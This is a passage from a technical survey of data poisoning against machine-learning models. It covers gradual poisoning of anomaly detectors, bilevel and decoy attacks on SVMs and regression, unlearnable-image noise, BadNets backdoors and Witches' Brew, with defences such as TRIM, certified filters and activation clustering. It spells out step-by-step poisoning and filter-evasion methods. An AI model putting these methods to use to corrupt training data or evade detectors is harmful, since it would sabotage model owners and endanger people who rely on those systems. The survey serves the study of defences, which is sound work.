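If the attacker controls 5 percent of the data and the cap is 1 percent, the bound on displacement is about 0.063 radii. On average, the cap prevents attacks that require a larger displacement than the bound allows. It does little when a tiny displacement is enough, or when the attacker supplies half the data, which raises the bound to slightly more than a full radius. In the web experiment, progress was about half as fast as i/n, so even the most demanding exploit needed a displacement of only about 0.17 radii. By the formula, an attacker would need roughly 15 percent of the traffic for that exploit and less for the others.

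The cap also requires someone to establish which alarms are false, and an attacker who only wants to stop the detector from learning could cause false alarms on purpose. The proof assumes that honest points keep coming from the same distribution. If normal traffic is drifting towards the malicious point, the drift helps the attacker and the bound no longer holds.

### Detectors built on neural networks

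Industrial plants use similar detectors to spot false sensor readings. Many rely on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The network learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large error suggests an attack. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether gradual poisoning also works on these detectors. The attacker reports false sensor values, such as a low water level in a full tank, and wants the detector to accept them. As with the PCA detector, the operator periodically retrains the detector on new readings that have raised no alert.

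Kravchik and Shabtai gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and its retraining schedule. They wrote two algorithms to produce the poison. One moves step by step from normal readings towards the planned attack, and the other calculates how each change to the training data would affect the retrained network. Both could make a detector miss the planned attack, but only for a few attack types and sizes. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, poisoning failed for all ten relevant attacks.

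They concluded that neural-network detectors for physical systems are more robust to poisoning than models for malware or images. That conclusion is rather broad for results from autoencoders and one real-world dataset. The threat model may also explain part of the resistance, because the attacker can't send one set of values to the detector and another to the plant's controller, so the poison has to mislead both. Poisoning did succeed in Kravchik and Shabtai's later work with Battista Biggio, which is the attack on industrial control systems that NIST lists under availability. Autoencoders can therefore make gradual poisoning harder, but a plant operator shouldn't count on them to prevent it.

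Malware classifiers pose a related problem, because both malware and legitimate software change over time. Some owners use a second model, a drift detector, to find programs that differ from the training data. Analysts inspect the most unusual ones, and the owner adds them to the next training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied an attacker who must get the classifier to label the malware as harmless and also keep the malware out of the 500 programs that the drift detector selects for inspection.

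This attack is a backdoor planted in a single round of retraining. The attacker first adds the trigger to harmless programs, which the owner trains on with their correct labels, and later adds it to malware. Against the classifier alone, 100 poisoned programs produced success rates of 87 to 100 percent on one dataset with more than 22,000 original training programs. Against the classifier and a drift detector together, adding more poison sometimes lowered the success rate.

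Yang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder inside the drift detector, which has to reconstruct every poisoned program and so must keep them distinguishable from one another. There is limited room near the centre of the harmless class, so as more poisoned programs arrive, the autoencoder moves anything with the trigger further out, where it looks unusual. In one test with a small autoencoder, the average distance of triggered malware from that centre grew from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs rose from 100 to 1,000. But with a larger autoencoder on the same dataset, the distance fell slightly. The effect depends on the detector's design, and an attacker who knows about it can avoid it by using less poison.

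The experiment also simplifies retraining, since every program the owner adds comes from the attacker. It doesn't show what would happen over many rounds in which analysts had to divide their attention between poisoned and honest programs.

### What a weekly comparison can see

An operator could compare each new detector with the previous one and not release the new one if the two differ too much. This check would probably catch a large one-week attack on the Abilene detector, because both the traffic on the route and the directions the detector keeps would change abruptly. Whether it would catch a boiling-frog attack depends on what the operator compares.

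Traffic volume is a poor measure for detecting this attack. A 5 percent rise in a week may be ordinary growth, and a weekly limit of 10 percent would never catch it, even though traffic would more than double in 15 weeks. The number of alarms is not much better, since the attacker adjusts the chaff to keep it low. A more direct test is to add simulated floods to recorded traffic and count how many the new detector misses. In the three-week attack, the share of missed floods rose from about 4 to 50 percent, or roughly 15 percentage points a week, which an operator testing the right route would be unlikely to overlook.

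An average over all routes could hide the damage. Twelve sites have 132 routes between them. If the detector gets worse on only one, a rise in its error rate there from 4 to 50 percent increases the average by only 0.35 percentage points over the entire attack. The operator would have to check each route separately, and ordinary weekly variation would cause some false alarms.

Even then, a slower attacker can stay below the limit. Suppose the operator blocks any detector that misses 5 percentage points more floods on some route than its predecessor did. An attacker who raises the miss rate by 2 points a week never triggers the rule and reaches 50 percent after 23 weeks, because each new detector is compared with an already poisoned one. Comparison with a fixed reference model would reveal the accumulated change, but it would also pick up 23 weeks of benign drift. The weekly rule still forces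 the attacker to keep control of the site and send chaff for months instead of weeks, which gives the operator more time to find the intrusion by other means.

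## Random noise and crafted points in linear models

The chaff on the Abilene network worked because the attacker chose the route along which it varied. Linear models are simple enough that we can calculate how much such a choice helps an attacker. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results, and picks one of two classes by whether the total is above or below a cut-off. Linear regression uses the same kind of total to predict a number, such as a price.

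### Labels flipped at random

Suppose someone flips each label in a two-class dataset with probability η, whatever the example. A classifier with true error e then disagrees with the recorded label in two cases. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is intact, or the classifier is right and the label has flipped. Adding the two probabilities gives

measured error = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

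With 20 percent of labels flipped at random, a classifier with a true error of 5 percent has a measured error of 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 23 percent, and one with a true error of 10 percent has a measured error of 26 percent. For any flip rate η below one half, the classifier with the lowest measured error also has the lowest true error, because the factor multiplying true error, 1 − 2η, is positive. When η is exactly one half, the labels contain no information.

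Random flips make the better classifier harder to identify from a small sample. Flipping 20 percent of the labels shrinks the gap between the two classifiers from 5 percentage points to 3, and flipping a fraction η multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data to make up for the noise. It needs 2.8 times as much at 20 percent, 25 times at 40 percent and 100 times at 45 percent. Someone who relabels by coin toss gets half the labels right, and so has to relabel 90 percent of the data to flip 45 percent of it.

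The derivation assumes that training minimises the number of errors. In practice, training usually minimises a smoother loss that penalises some errors more than others, so random flips can do more harm than the formula suggests. The owner can also misjudge the harm if the test labels contain the same noise, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time then appears to be right only 77 percent of the time.

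### Labels chosen by an attacker

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary who controls a share β of the examples and can give them any content and any label. They showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below ε for every possible distribution of data unless

β < ε / (1 + ε)

To guarantee an error below 5 percent, the adversary's share must therefore be less than about 4.8 percent.

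The review filter example shows where this limit comes from. Suppose 500 of 10,000 honest reviews concern kitchenware, and all 500 are genuine. The attacker adds copies of these 500 reviews labelled "fake". The training data now contain each kitchenware review once with each label, so an algorithm cannot tell from the data which labels are honest. If it learns the wrong ones, it will misclassify all kitchenware reviews, which make up 5 percent of honest reviews. The attacker supplied 500 of 10,500 examples, or 4.8 percent. Random flips at the same rate would mislabel only about 24 of the 500 kitchenware reviews, leaving the large majority correct.

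This is a limit on what the best algorithm can guarantee, and an ordinary linear model can do much worse. A linear model uses one set of weights for all inputs, so poisoned points in one region of the input space also change its predictions elsewhere.

### How far a few points can move an average

An attacker's influence on an average depends on where the poisoned points lie as well as how many there are. If a fraction α of the points lie together at distance d from the honest average, they move the average by αd, so 3% of the points at a distance of 50 move it by 1.5. Direction also matters. If the attacker controls 300 of 10,000 points, which is also 3%, and scatters them at the same distance in random directions, they mostly cancel out and typically move the average by only about 0.09.

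The obvious defence is to remove outliers. A filter that discards every point more than 5 units from the honest average limits the shift to 0.03 × 5 = 0.15, a tenth of the unfiltered shift.

In practice the owner doesn't know the honest average and has to estimate it from data that include the poison. The attacker can then place points 5 units from the shifted average, and the limit becomes 5α/(1 − α), the same form as Kloft and Laskov's bound for an online detector. With 3 percent poison the limit rises only from 0.15 to 0.155, but with 30 percent it rises from 1.5 to 2.1.

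### Searching for the worst points

The most harmful position is harder to find for a classifier, because the attacker has to predict how each candidate point would change the model. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) searches for this position when the target is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between two classes. An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the model's total for input x. The loss grows the further a point lies on the wrong side.

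The search is an example of bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another:

maximise W(θ\*) over the poisoned points, where θ\* minimises L(θ) on the honest and poisoned points together

L is the training loss, and W is the loss on separate, clean validation data. The owner solves the inner problem by training the model, and the attacker solves the outer one by choosing the points. Biggio and colleagues did this for one point at a time:

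1. Copy a training example from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM with this point included and measure its loss on the validation data.
3. Calculate which small change to the point would increase that loss most.
4. Move the point slightly in that direction, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

Step 3 is difficult because the point affects the validation loss only through the trained weights. But at the end of training the slope of the training loss is zero, and it must still be zero after the point moves and the owner retrains. This condition determines how the weights respond:

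∂θ/∂x = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂x

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. To find the direction in which to move the crafted point, the attacker multiplies the change in the trained weights per small change in the point by the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In their example runs, a single crafted image raised the error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The search starts with one randomly flipped label, which the lower figures already include, so the increase comes entirely from altering the image. In one case, the search straightened the bottom of a 7 until it looked more like a 1.

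These experiments used small training sets without filtering the data, and the attacker knew all of the training data. The results varied widely between runs. The method also relied on a training problem with a well-behaved solution, which neural networks lack. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) later extended it to neural networks, using less computation to calculate the direction.

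### Regression and trimming

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, applied the search to linear regression, where the attacker can also choose the number attached to each point. They used 1,400 records from each of three datasets, covering doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They split the records equally among training, validation and testing, and poisoned 4 to 20 percent of the training data. All values lay between 0 and 1, and they measured damage by the mean squared error on the test records.

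With 20 percent poison, an attack adapted from earlier work on classifiers gave a house-price model an error of 0.054, while the paper's best attack raised it to 0.369. The largest increase the paper reports over a clean model is 155.7-fold. If that figure refers to this model, the error before poisoning was about 0.0024. In that case, the typical distance from the right answer rose from about 0.05 to 0.61. Always guessing the middle of the range would do better, since that guess would never be off by more than 0.5.

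In the warfarin results, 20 percent poison changed half of the predicted doses by at least 139 percent and a tenth by at least 359 percent. At 8 percent poison, half of the doses changed by at least 75 percent. A test on trusted patient records would easily reveal damage of this size.

An attacker can achieve much of this without the full search. Jagielski and colleagues also tried drawing random points with the same mean and covariance as the training data, pushing their features to the ends of the allowed range, and setting their target values to 0 or 1, whichever did more harm. This took a fraction of a second, while the search took several minutes. It was usually somewhat less effective than the search, though it did 11 percent more damage in one test on the loan data.

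Older methods of robust regression didn't reliably stop these attacks, because the poisoned points resembled clean ones. On the house-price data, poisoning raised the error of one model 60-fold. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and looks for one with few outliers, still left the error at 4.7 times the clean error. Huber regression, which reduces the influence of badly fitted points, made the error 3.3 times worse than with no defence. RONI, the test developed for spam filters, made it 18 percent worse, because no single point had a large enough effect to stand out.

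Their own defence, TRIM, trains only on the points that the model fits best. If the owner believes that n of the points are honest, it works like this:

1. Fit a model to n points chosen at random.
2. Calculate the gap between the predicted and recorded value for every point in the dataset.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest gaps and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

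TRIM may keep some poisoned points, but only those close to the fitted line, where they have little influence. For the two types of regression that Jagielski and colleagues tested most closely, TRIM brought the error to within 1 percent of the clean model's, or below it.

They also proved a guarantee that holds for any poison. Let α be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of honest ones. For regression without a penalty on large weights, the best possible trimmed model's error on a share 1 − α of the honest points is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's training error. With 20 poisoned points for every 100 honest ones, the factor is 1.25. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the remaining honest points, and TRIM may not find the best possible trimmed model.

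A more practical problem is that the owner has to guess how much of the data is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with different guesses and found that its success depends heavily on them. Guessing too low or too high increases the error. If 100 of 1,000 points are poisoned, an owner who expects 50 keeps at least 50 poisoned points. An owner who expects 200 throws away at least 100 honest points, which may include rare but important cases.

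### Limits that hold for every attack

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) instead calculated the most damage any attack could do to an SVM protected by a particular pair of outlier filters. The sphere filter removes points too far from the centre of their class, while the slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres.

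For a given model θ, an attacker can do no worse than put all the poison where the loss is highest among the points that the filter accepts. The training loss, averaged over the n honest points, is then at most

U(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y)

The sum covers the honest points, the maximum covers all points the filter accepts, and ε is the number of poisoned points divided by n. Training minimizes loss, so the minimum of U over all models is an upper limit on the damage from any attack. The algorithm that finds this minimum also collects the worst points along the way, and these form an actual attack. If the damage from this attack comes close to the limit, then the limit is not far above the worst possible damage.

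Steinhardt and colleagues began with an ideal filter based on the true class centres. On images of the digits 1 and 7 and of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4 percent, even with 30 poisoned points for every 100 honest ones. The certified limits were 7 percent for the digits and 10 percent for the animals. Copies of honest points with the wrong label were much less effective than the calculated attack. But on film reviews from IMDB, 3 percent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 percent despite the ideal filter.

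They attribute the difference to the huge number of irrelevant words in the reviews. If points have k independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, their typical distance from the centre is √k, which is 10 for 100 features and 100 for 10,000. A filter that keeps most honest points needs a radius of about that size, so 3 percent poison can move the centre by about 0.3 with 100 features and 3 with 10,000. If the extra features are irrelevant, they don't move the two classes further apart, so the same fraction of poison does much more harm.

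A real filter has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. With up to 5 percent poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image datasets were safe. With 30 percent poison, the error rose from 1 to 40 percent on digits and from 1 to 22 percent on dogs and fish. The poison shifted the centres, which rotated the line between them, and the slab filter then accepted points it would originally have rejected.

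An owner with some trusted data can avoid this problem by calculating the filter from those data alone. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analysed such filters for models that learn from one example at a time. In some arrangements of the data, no amount of poison could produce the model the attacker wanted, but in others the attacker could get very close with relatively few points. A clean reference set keeps poison from affecting the filter, but doesn't guarantee that the filter is strict enough to stop an attack.

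Calculating the certificates requires clean data, so they are more useful for comparing defences during design than for certifying a model already trained on suspect data. The calculation also assumes that training loss is a good guide to test loss and that removing legitimate outliers has little effect.

### Points crafted to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who take the filter into account. They tested the sphere and slab filters along with three others, which remove points that

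- lie far from their five nearest neighbours,
- have a high loss under a model trained on all the data, or
- don't fit the main directions of variation, as in the network detector.

Each filter removed 5 percent of each class, while the attacker added poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data.

These last three filters are vulnerable to bunched poison. A point surrounded by copies of itself has close neighbours, and a large enough bunch pulls the model and the main directions towards it. Koh and colleagues proved that bunching need not weaken an attack on an SVM. If the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class, the attacker needs only two distinct points, one per class, repeated as needed, to produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. Checking for duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. The sphere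 and slab filters depend on the class centres, which are harder to move with so little poison, so the attacker searches for the most damaging points that those filters will accept.

Two of their three attacks avoid the slow bilevel search by choosing the outcome first. The attacker picks a "decoy" model that does badly on the test data but fits the honest training data reasonably well. One attack then looks for poisoned points that make the slope of the total training loss zero at the decoy:

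Σ ∇ℓ(decoy; honest points) + Σ ∇ℓ(decoy; poisoned points) = 0

Training on the combined data then produces the decoy or something close to it. On a collection of Enron email, this attack took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17 percent, while an improved version of the older search took 286 minutes. The attacker can also require the poison to have a low loss under the decoy, so that a loss-based filter will keep it. TRIM works on a similar principle. Jagielski and colleagues tested it only against attackers who didn't plan for it, so its excellent results may not hold against one who does.

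The table compares the main results. For Koh and colleagues, the final column shows the error with whichever filter worked best.

| Study | Data | Filter | Poison per 100 clean points | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Digits 1 and 7 | True centres known | 30 | 1% | At most 4% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Digits 1 and 7 | Centres estimated from poisoned data | 30 | 1% | 40% |
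| Steinhardt and colleagues | IMDB reviews | True centres known | 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Koh and colleagues | Dogs and fish | Best of those tested | 3 | 1% | 8% |
| Koh and colleagues | Enron email | Best of those tested | 3 | 3% | 24% |
| Koh and colleagues | IMDB reviews | Best of those tested | 3 | 12% | 29% |

Three percent poison had no appreciable effect on classification of the digits 1 and 7, as the earlier certificates had predicted. An attack that only flipped labels, even well-chosen ones, was much weaker than one that altered the features.

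The figures for text are close to a worst case, since the attacker knew the training data, the test data and the training method. The loss-based filter greatly reduced the damage when the owner used a different loss function or trained for only one pass through the data. A poisoned email might also look odd to a person, because the attack chooses word counts without regard to grammar, but few owners can read all their training data.

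### What later work confirmed and changed

Later research has largely confirmed that outlier filters fail against attackers who plan for them. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) notes that these filters have worked against attackers who ignored detection, but can fail when poisoned points "collude". *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces the weakness to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data. Filters also struggle against targeted attacks on neural networks. In a *Witches' Brew* (2020) test on small photographs, a filter that discarded 500 images caught 248 poisoned ones, while discarding 500 at random would have caught about 200.

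Regularisation is a more contested defence. It penalises large weights, which limits the influence of any one point, but Koh and colleagues found that increasing it often made their attacks more harmful, because the model could no longer fit both the poison and the honest data. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* reached a more favourable conclusion. An owner therefore can't assume that a stronger penalty is safer, and should test several strengths on trusted data.

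Certification now also extends beyond the linear models of 2017. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) develops guarantees for models trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used for neural networks. Its approach covers backdoors as well as general loss of accuracy.

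## Image classifiers with noise on every image or hidden triggers

Poisoning attacks on neural networks that classify photographs can be much harder to see than attacks on linear models, which usually add extreme points or wrong labels. An availability attacker may alter every training image too slightly for people to notice and leave all the labels correct. An integrity attacker usually alters far fewer images, either to plant a trigger or to get one particular photograph misclassified.

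Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs. Each is 32 pixels square and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cats, ships or trucks. A good network classifies about 95 percent of the test images correctly, and random guessing gets 10 percent.

### Noise that makes images unlearnable

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed that people add a little noise to their photographs before posting them online, to stop companies from training on them. Researchers class this as an availability attack because the same noise would ruin a training set if a saboteur added it.

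The noise is unusual because it makes the training loss smaller. Huang and colleagues call it error-minimising noise and calculate it by solving

min over θ of Σ [ min over δᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ], with every value of δᵢ between −ε and ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and δᵢ is the noise added to image xᵢ, whose correct label is yᵢ. The limit ε is usually 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the noise changes each value by at most 8, or about 3 percent of the range.

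Unlike in the bilevel search used against support vector machines, both levels of this "min-min" problem lower the same loss, so the attacker can simply alternate between them:

1. Train a randomly initialised network for a few steps on the noisy images.
2. Hold its weights fixed and adjust the noise on each image to reduce the loss further.
3. Repeat both steps until the loss falls below a chosen threshold.

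Huang and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on the noisy images. Its accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95 percent to 20 percent. When they gave all images of a class the same noise pattern, accuracy fell to 16 percent. Other researchers' results with separate noise for each image vary widely. Zhu, Yu and Gao measured 10 percent in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023), but the accuracy was 37 percent in a later test with a network that reached only 81 percent on clean data.

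The noise works because a network learns from its errors. An image that it already classifies correctly with high confidence barely changes its weights. If the noise alone is enough to predict the label, the loss soon approaches zero, and further training teaches the network little about what a cat or a truck looks like. Clean test images don't contain the noise, so the network has learned almost nothing that helps classify them.

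Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found evidence for this explanation by training a linear model on the noise without the pictures. It classified error-minimising noise with 100 percent accuracy, but its accuracy on clean photographs was only 49.9 percent. They then made easily separable noise without optimisation, by drawing random points around a different corner of a hypercube for each class and turning them into image patterns. This took several seconds for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, the synthetic noise and error-minimising noise both reduced accuracy to about 19 percent.

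Random noise of the same size can be nearly harmless or just as destructive, depending on how the attacker assigns it. Noise drawn separately for each image contains no information about the label, so the network can't use it as a shortcut, and Huang and colleagues found it far less effective than error-minimising noise. Zhu and colleagues instead drew one random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 values for each class. A network trained on these images classified only 10.5 percent of clean test images correctly.

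Such faint patterns are easy to learn because their effect adds up across the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a linear model multiplies each value by the matching value of the class pattern and sums the results, the pattern adds 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.0, while the photograph's positive and negative terms largely cancel. Zhu and colleagues tried this model, and it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 noisy training images correctly. They also proved that patterns of this kind make a dataset linearly separable if the images are large enough. For 50,000 images in ten classes, though, their bound only becomes informative at about 290 by 290 pixels, so the evidence for CIFAR-10's smaller images is experimental.

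An owner can miss the damage by testing the model only on poisoned images. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on images with error-minimising noise and held back some of the poisoned images for validation. The network scored 99.99 percent on the held-back images and 10.02 percent on clean ones. If an owner splits one downloaded dataset into training and validation sets, as is usual, the poisoned model would therefore look excellent.

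### When some of the images stay clean

Including some clean images in the training set removes most of the noise's effect. If 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set is clean, a network that relies on the noise misclassifies many of those 10,000 images. The high loss on these images keeps changing the weights until the network has learned from the pictures themselves, and what it learns also works on clean test images.

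By a saboteur's standard, the attack has then failed, but an owner who wants privacy judges it differently. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, describe protection as successful if training on the clean and protected images together is no better than training on the clean images alone, so protection can succeed even when the model is accurate.

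Zhe and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, tried to make the attack work on mixtures. They argue that earlier methods fail because the two levels of the search conflict: training lowers the loss on clean images while the attacker tries to raise it. Their parameter matching attack avoids this by choosing a bad model in advance, much like the decoy models in the attacks on outlier filters. The attacker trains two networks side by side:

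1. The first trains on some clean images and on the attacker's own images with random wrong labels, so it becomes a bad classifier.
2. The second trains on the same clean images and on the attacker's images with correct labels and added noise.
3. After each training step, the attacker adjusts the noise to bring the second network's weights closer to the first's.

The attacker needs only images similar to the clean ones the victim will use, and doesn't need to know which ones those are. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, which is about 94 percent without poison.

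| Share of images altered | Error-minimising noise, up to 25/255 | Parameter matching, up to 8/255 | Parameter matching, up to 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 60.2% |
| 100% | 19.2% | Not tested | 19.4% |

Zhe and Sakuma describe this as the first attack of its type to reduce performance by more than 30 percent when part of the data is clean. A drop that large requires altering at least 60 percent of the images in CIFAR-10 and 80 percent in a dataset of house-number photographs. On a subset of ImageNet, the largest drop was about 25 percentage points. The attack also needs noise of up to 25/255, which is roughly a tenth of the colour range and three times the usual limit. At the usual limit, it was no better than the older method.

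*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) instead uses noise designed to raise the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the data. Adding this noise to every image reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.12 to 28.12 percent. That is less damage than Huang and colleagues reported, but accuracy also fell noticeably at every tested mixture of clean and noisy images.

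### Patches and single targets

A mixture of clean and altered images is what an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. BadNets, an attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2017, works as follows:

1. Choose some training images and add the same small patch to each, such as a bright square in one corner.
2. Change their labels to the class the attacker wants.
3. Leave the other images alone, and let the owner train as usual.

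The network can fit both the clean and the patched images by learning real features from the clean ones and learning that the patch overrides those features. A network trained on an unlearnable dataset also learns to rely on an added signal, but it doesn't learn the real features. Test images lack the added signal in both cases, and the backdoored network classifies them correctly because it can use the real features instead.

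On handwritten digits, BadNets reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points, yet the network misclassified almost every image with the trigger. The attack succeeded even when only 10 percent of the training images contained the trigger. On US traffic signs, a yellow square the size of a sticky note made the network classify more than 90 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

The loss of clean accuracy is sometimes larger. In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10 to plant backdoors in VGG16, another standard network. BadNets had an attack success rate of 95 percent but reduced clean accuracy from 89 to 83 percent. An owner who had trained the same network on trusted data would notice the drop, but someone without that comparison might think 83 percent was the best the network could do.

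The attack in *Witches' Brew* needs neither a trigger nor wrong labels, and the filter described in the previous section missed most of its poison. Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify one particular photograph of an otter as a dog. The attacker can't put that photograph in the training data, but can add slight noise to correctly labelled photographs of dogs. The attacker tries to choose noise that makes a training step on those photographs have the same effect as a step on the otter photograph labelled "dog".

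The direction of a training step depends on the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights. Let g_t be the gradient for the otter with the label "dog", and g_p the combined gradient for the noisy dogs with their correct label. A small step of size τ on the dogs changes the otter's loss by about

−τ · g_t · g_p = −τ · ‖g_t‖ · ‖g_p‖ · cos(g_t, g_p)

The attacker therefore searches for noise that brings the cosine as close to 1 as possible. Whenever the cosine is positive, a small training step that fits the dogs also moves the otter towards the wrong label. The attacker calculates the noise on their own network and relies on the match lasting long enough in the victim's network.

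In a benchmark on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 1 percent of the training images by at most 8/255 per pixel and succeeded in 45 of 100 trials against ResNet-18. Using four networks to calculate the noise raised the number of successes to 55. If only the target's classification changes, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images that includes the target, but an ordinary test set wouldn't include it.

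The table compares the two kinds of attack.

| Attack | Goal | Share of training images altered | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise, in Huang and colleagues | Availability | 100% | 95% to 20% | Not applicable |
| Parameter matching, in Zhe and Sakuma | Availability | 80% | 94% to 60% | Not applicable |
| BadNets on handwritten digits | Integrity | 10% was enough | Falls by at most 0.17 points | Over 99% |
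| BadNets on CIFAR-10, in He and colleagues | Integrity | Not stated | 89% to 83% | 95% |
| *Witches' Brew* on CIFAR-10 | Integrity | 1% | Falls by 0.01 points if only the target changes | 45% |

A test on independent clean images would immediately reveal either availability attack. It would give little or no warning of *Witches' Brew* or the original BadNets, even though BadNets causes a classifier to misclassify a stop sign that has a note stuck on it.

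### Detecting and removing the noise

Unlearnable images are effective because simple models can easily fit their noise, and this also makes the images easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues train a simple model on the suspect dataset and flag the data if the model classifies more than about 70 percent of the training images correctly. On clean CIFAR-10, their best linear model reached 46.5 percent accuracy. Common training techniques such as cropping and flipping images can stop a linear model from fitting the noise, so the researchers also use a two-layer network. A three-layer network would fit even clean images too well for the test to work.

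The 70 percent threshold could raise a false alarm on clean data. A two-layer network trained by Yu and colleagues classified 70.1 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, just over the threshold. The two groups used different settings, but an owner should still set the threshold using trusted images of a similar kind.

Another check by Zhu and colleagues adds a large constant, such as half the colour range, to every value in the training images. This destroys much of the picture but preserves the differences between noise patterns. The owner trains on the altered images and tests on held-back images without the constant. If accuracy stays high, the network is probably relying on the noise. For five kinds of noise, accuracy stayed above 90 percent with constants of this size.

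Attackers can avoid the most obvious version of these tests. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues examined autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on its neighbours according to a rule specific to the class. A linear model matched only 39.6 percent of this noise to the right class, compared with 53.9 percent of clean photographs. The noise still makes data unlearnable, so linear separability can't fully explain how these attacks work. However, Zhu and colleagues report that two-layer networks can detect this noise too.

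An owner who collects images from several sources can also train a separate model on each source and test every model on clean images. Zhe and Sakuma found that this identified the poisoned sources in their attack every time, because a model trained only on altered images does badly on clean ones. The method takes a lot of computation when there are many sources, and it wouldn't work if the attacker had spread the altered images evenly among them.

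Removing the noise is often possible without knowing exactly what it looks like. Orthogonal projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed, uses the attacker's shortcut to find it:

1. Train a linear model on the suspect images, which gives one list of weights for each class.
2. Convert these lists into a set of directions Q at right angles to one another.
3. Subtract the part of each image that lies along those directions, X − QQᵀX, and train the real network on the result.

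The formula is the same one the PCA detector uses for its residual. With ten classes, the owner removes only ten directions out of 3,072, so most of the image remains. The method works well against noise that is the same for a whole class. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets (2024)* notes that it is less effective against autoregressive noise and tries nonlinear changes to the images instead. Against parameter matching with 40 percent of the images altered, projection lowered accuracy from 72 percent to 57 percent.

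Compression is even simpler. Liu, Zhao and Larson reported in 2023 that JPEG compression or conversion to greyscale restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to an average of about 82 percent across twelve kinds of noise. Both remove fine detail or colour differences that the noise depends on but a person hardly misses. The better choice depends on the noise, and applying compression without checking may lose some accuracy on clean data.

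Adversarial training is a more general defence. At each step, the owner alters every training image, within a fixed limit, to increase the loss as much as possible, then trains on the altered version. These alterations can cancel a faint shortcut, which makes it unreliable. Searching for them makes training much slower, and the limit has to be large enough. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the attacker's noise limit is more than four times the owner's, noise exists that survives the training. An owner's limit below 2/255 would therefore offer no guarantee against noise of 8/255.

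"Robust unlearnable examples" were designed to withstand adversarial training, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that changing a few training settings let models learn from them again. The parameter matching attack resisted adversarial training better. With every image altered, adversarial training raised accuracy from 19 to 45 percent, and with 80 percent altered, only from 60 to 63 percent. Even when a defence works, the model usually loses some of the original accuracy.

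### Looking for a backdoor inside the network

Detecting a backdoor is harder because the network classifies clean images accurately. Many defences instead examine the activations of its last hidden layer, the numbers it uses to compute the class. A real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker may have the same label in the training data, but the network uses different features to assign that label.

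Activation clustering collects the network's activations for all training images with a given label, reduces them to fewer dimensions and splits them into two groups. In a clean class, the groups tend to be similar in size. A small, distinct group suggests that someone has planted images, which the owner can inspect or remove before retraining.

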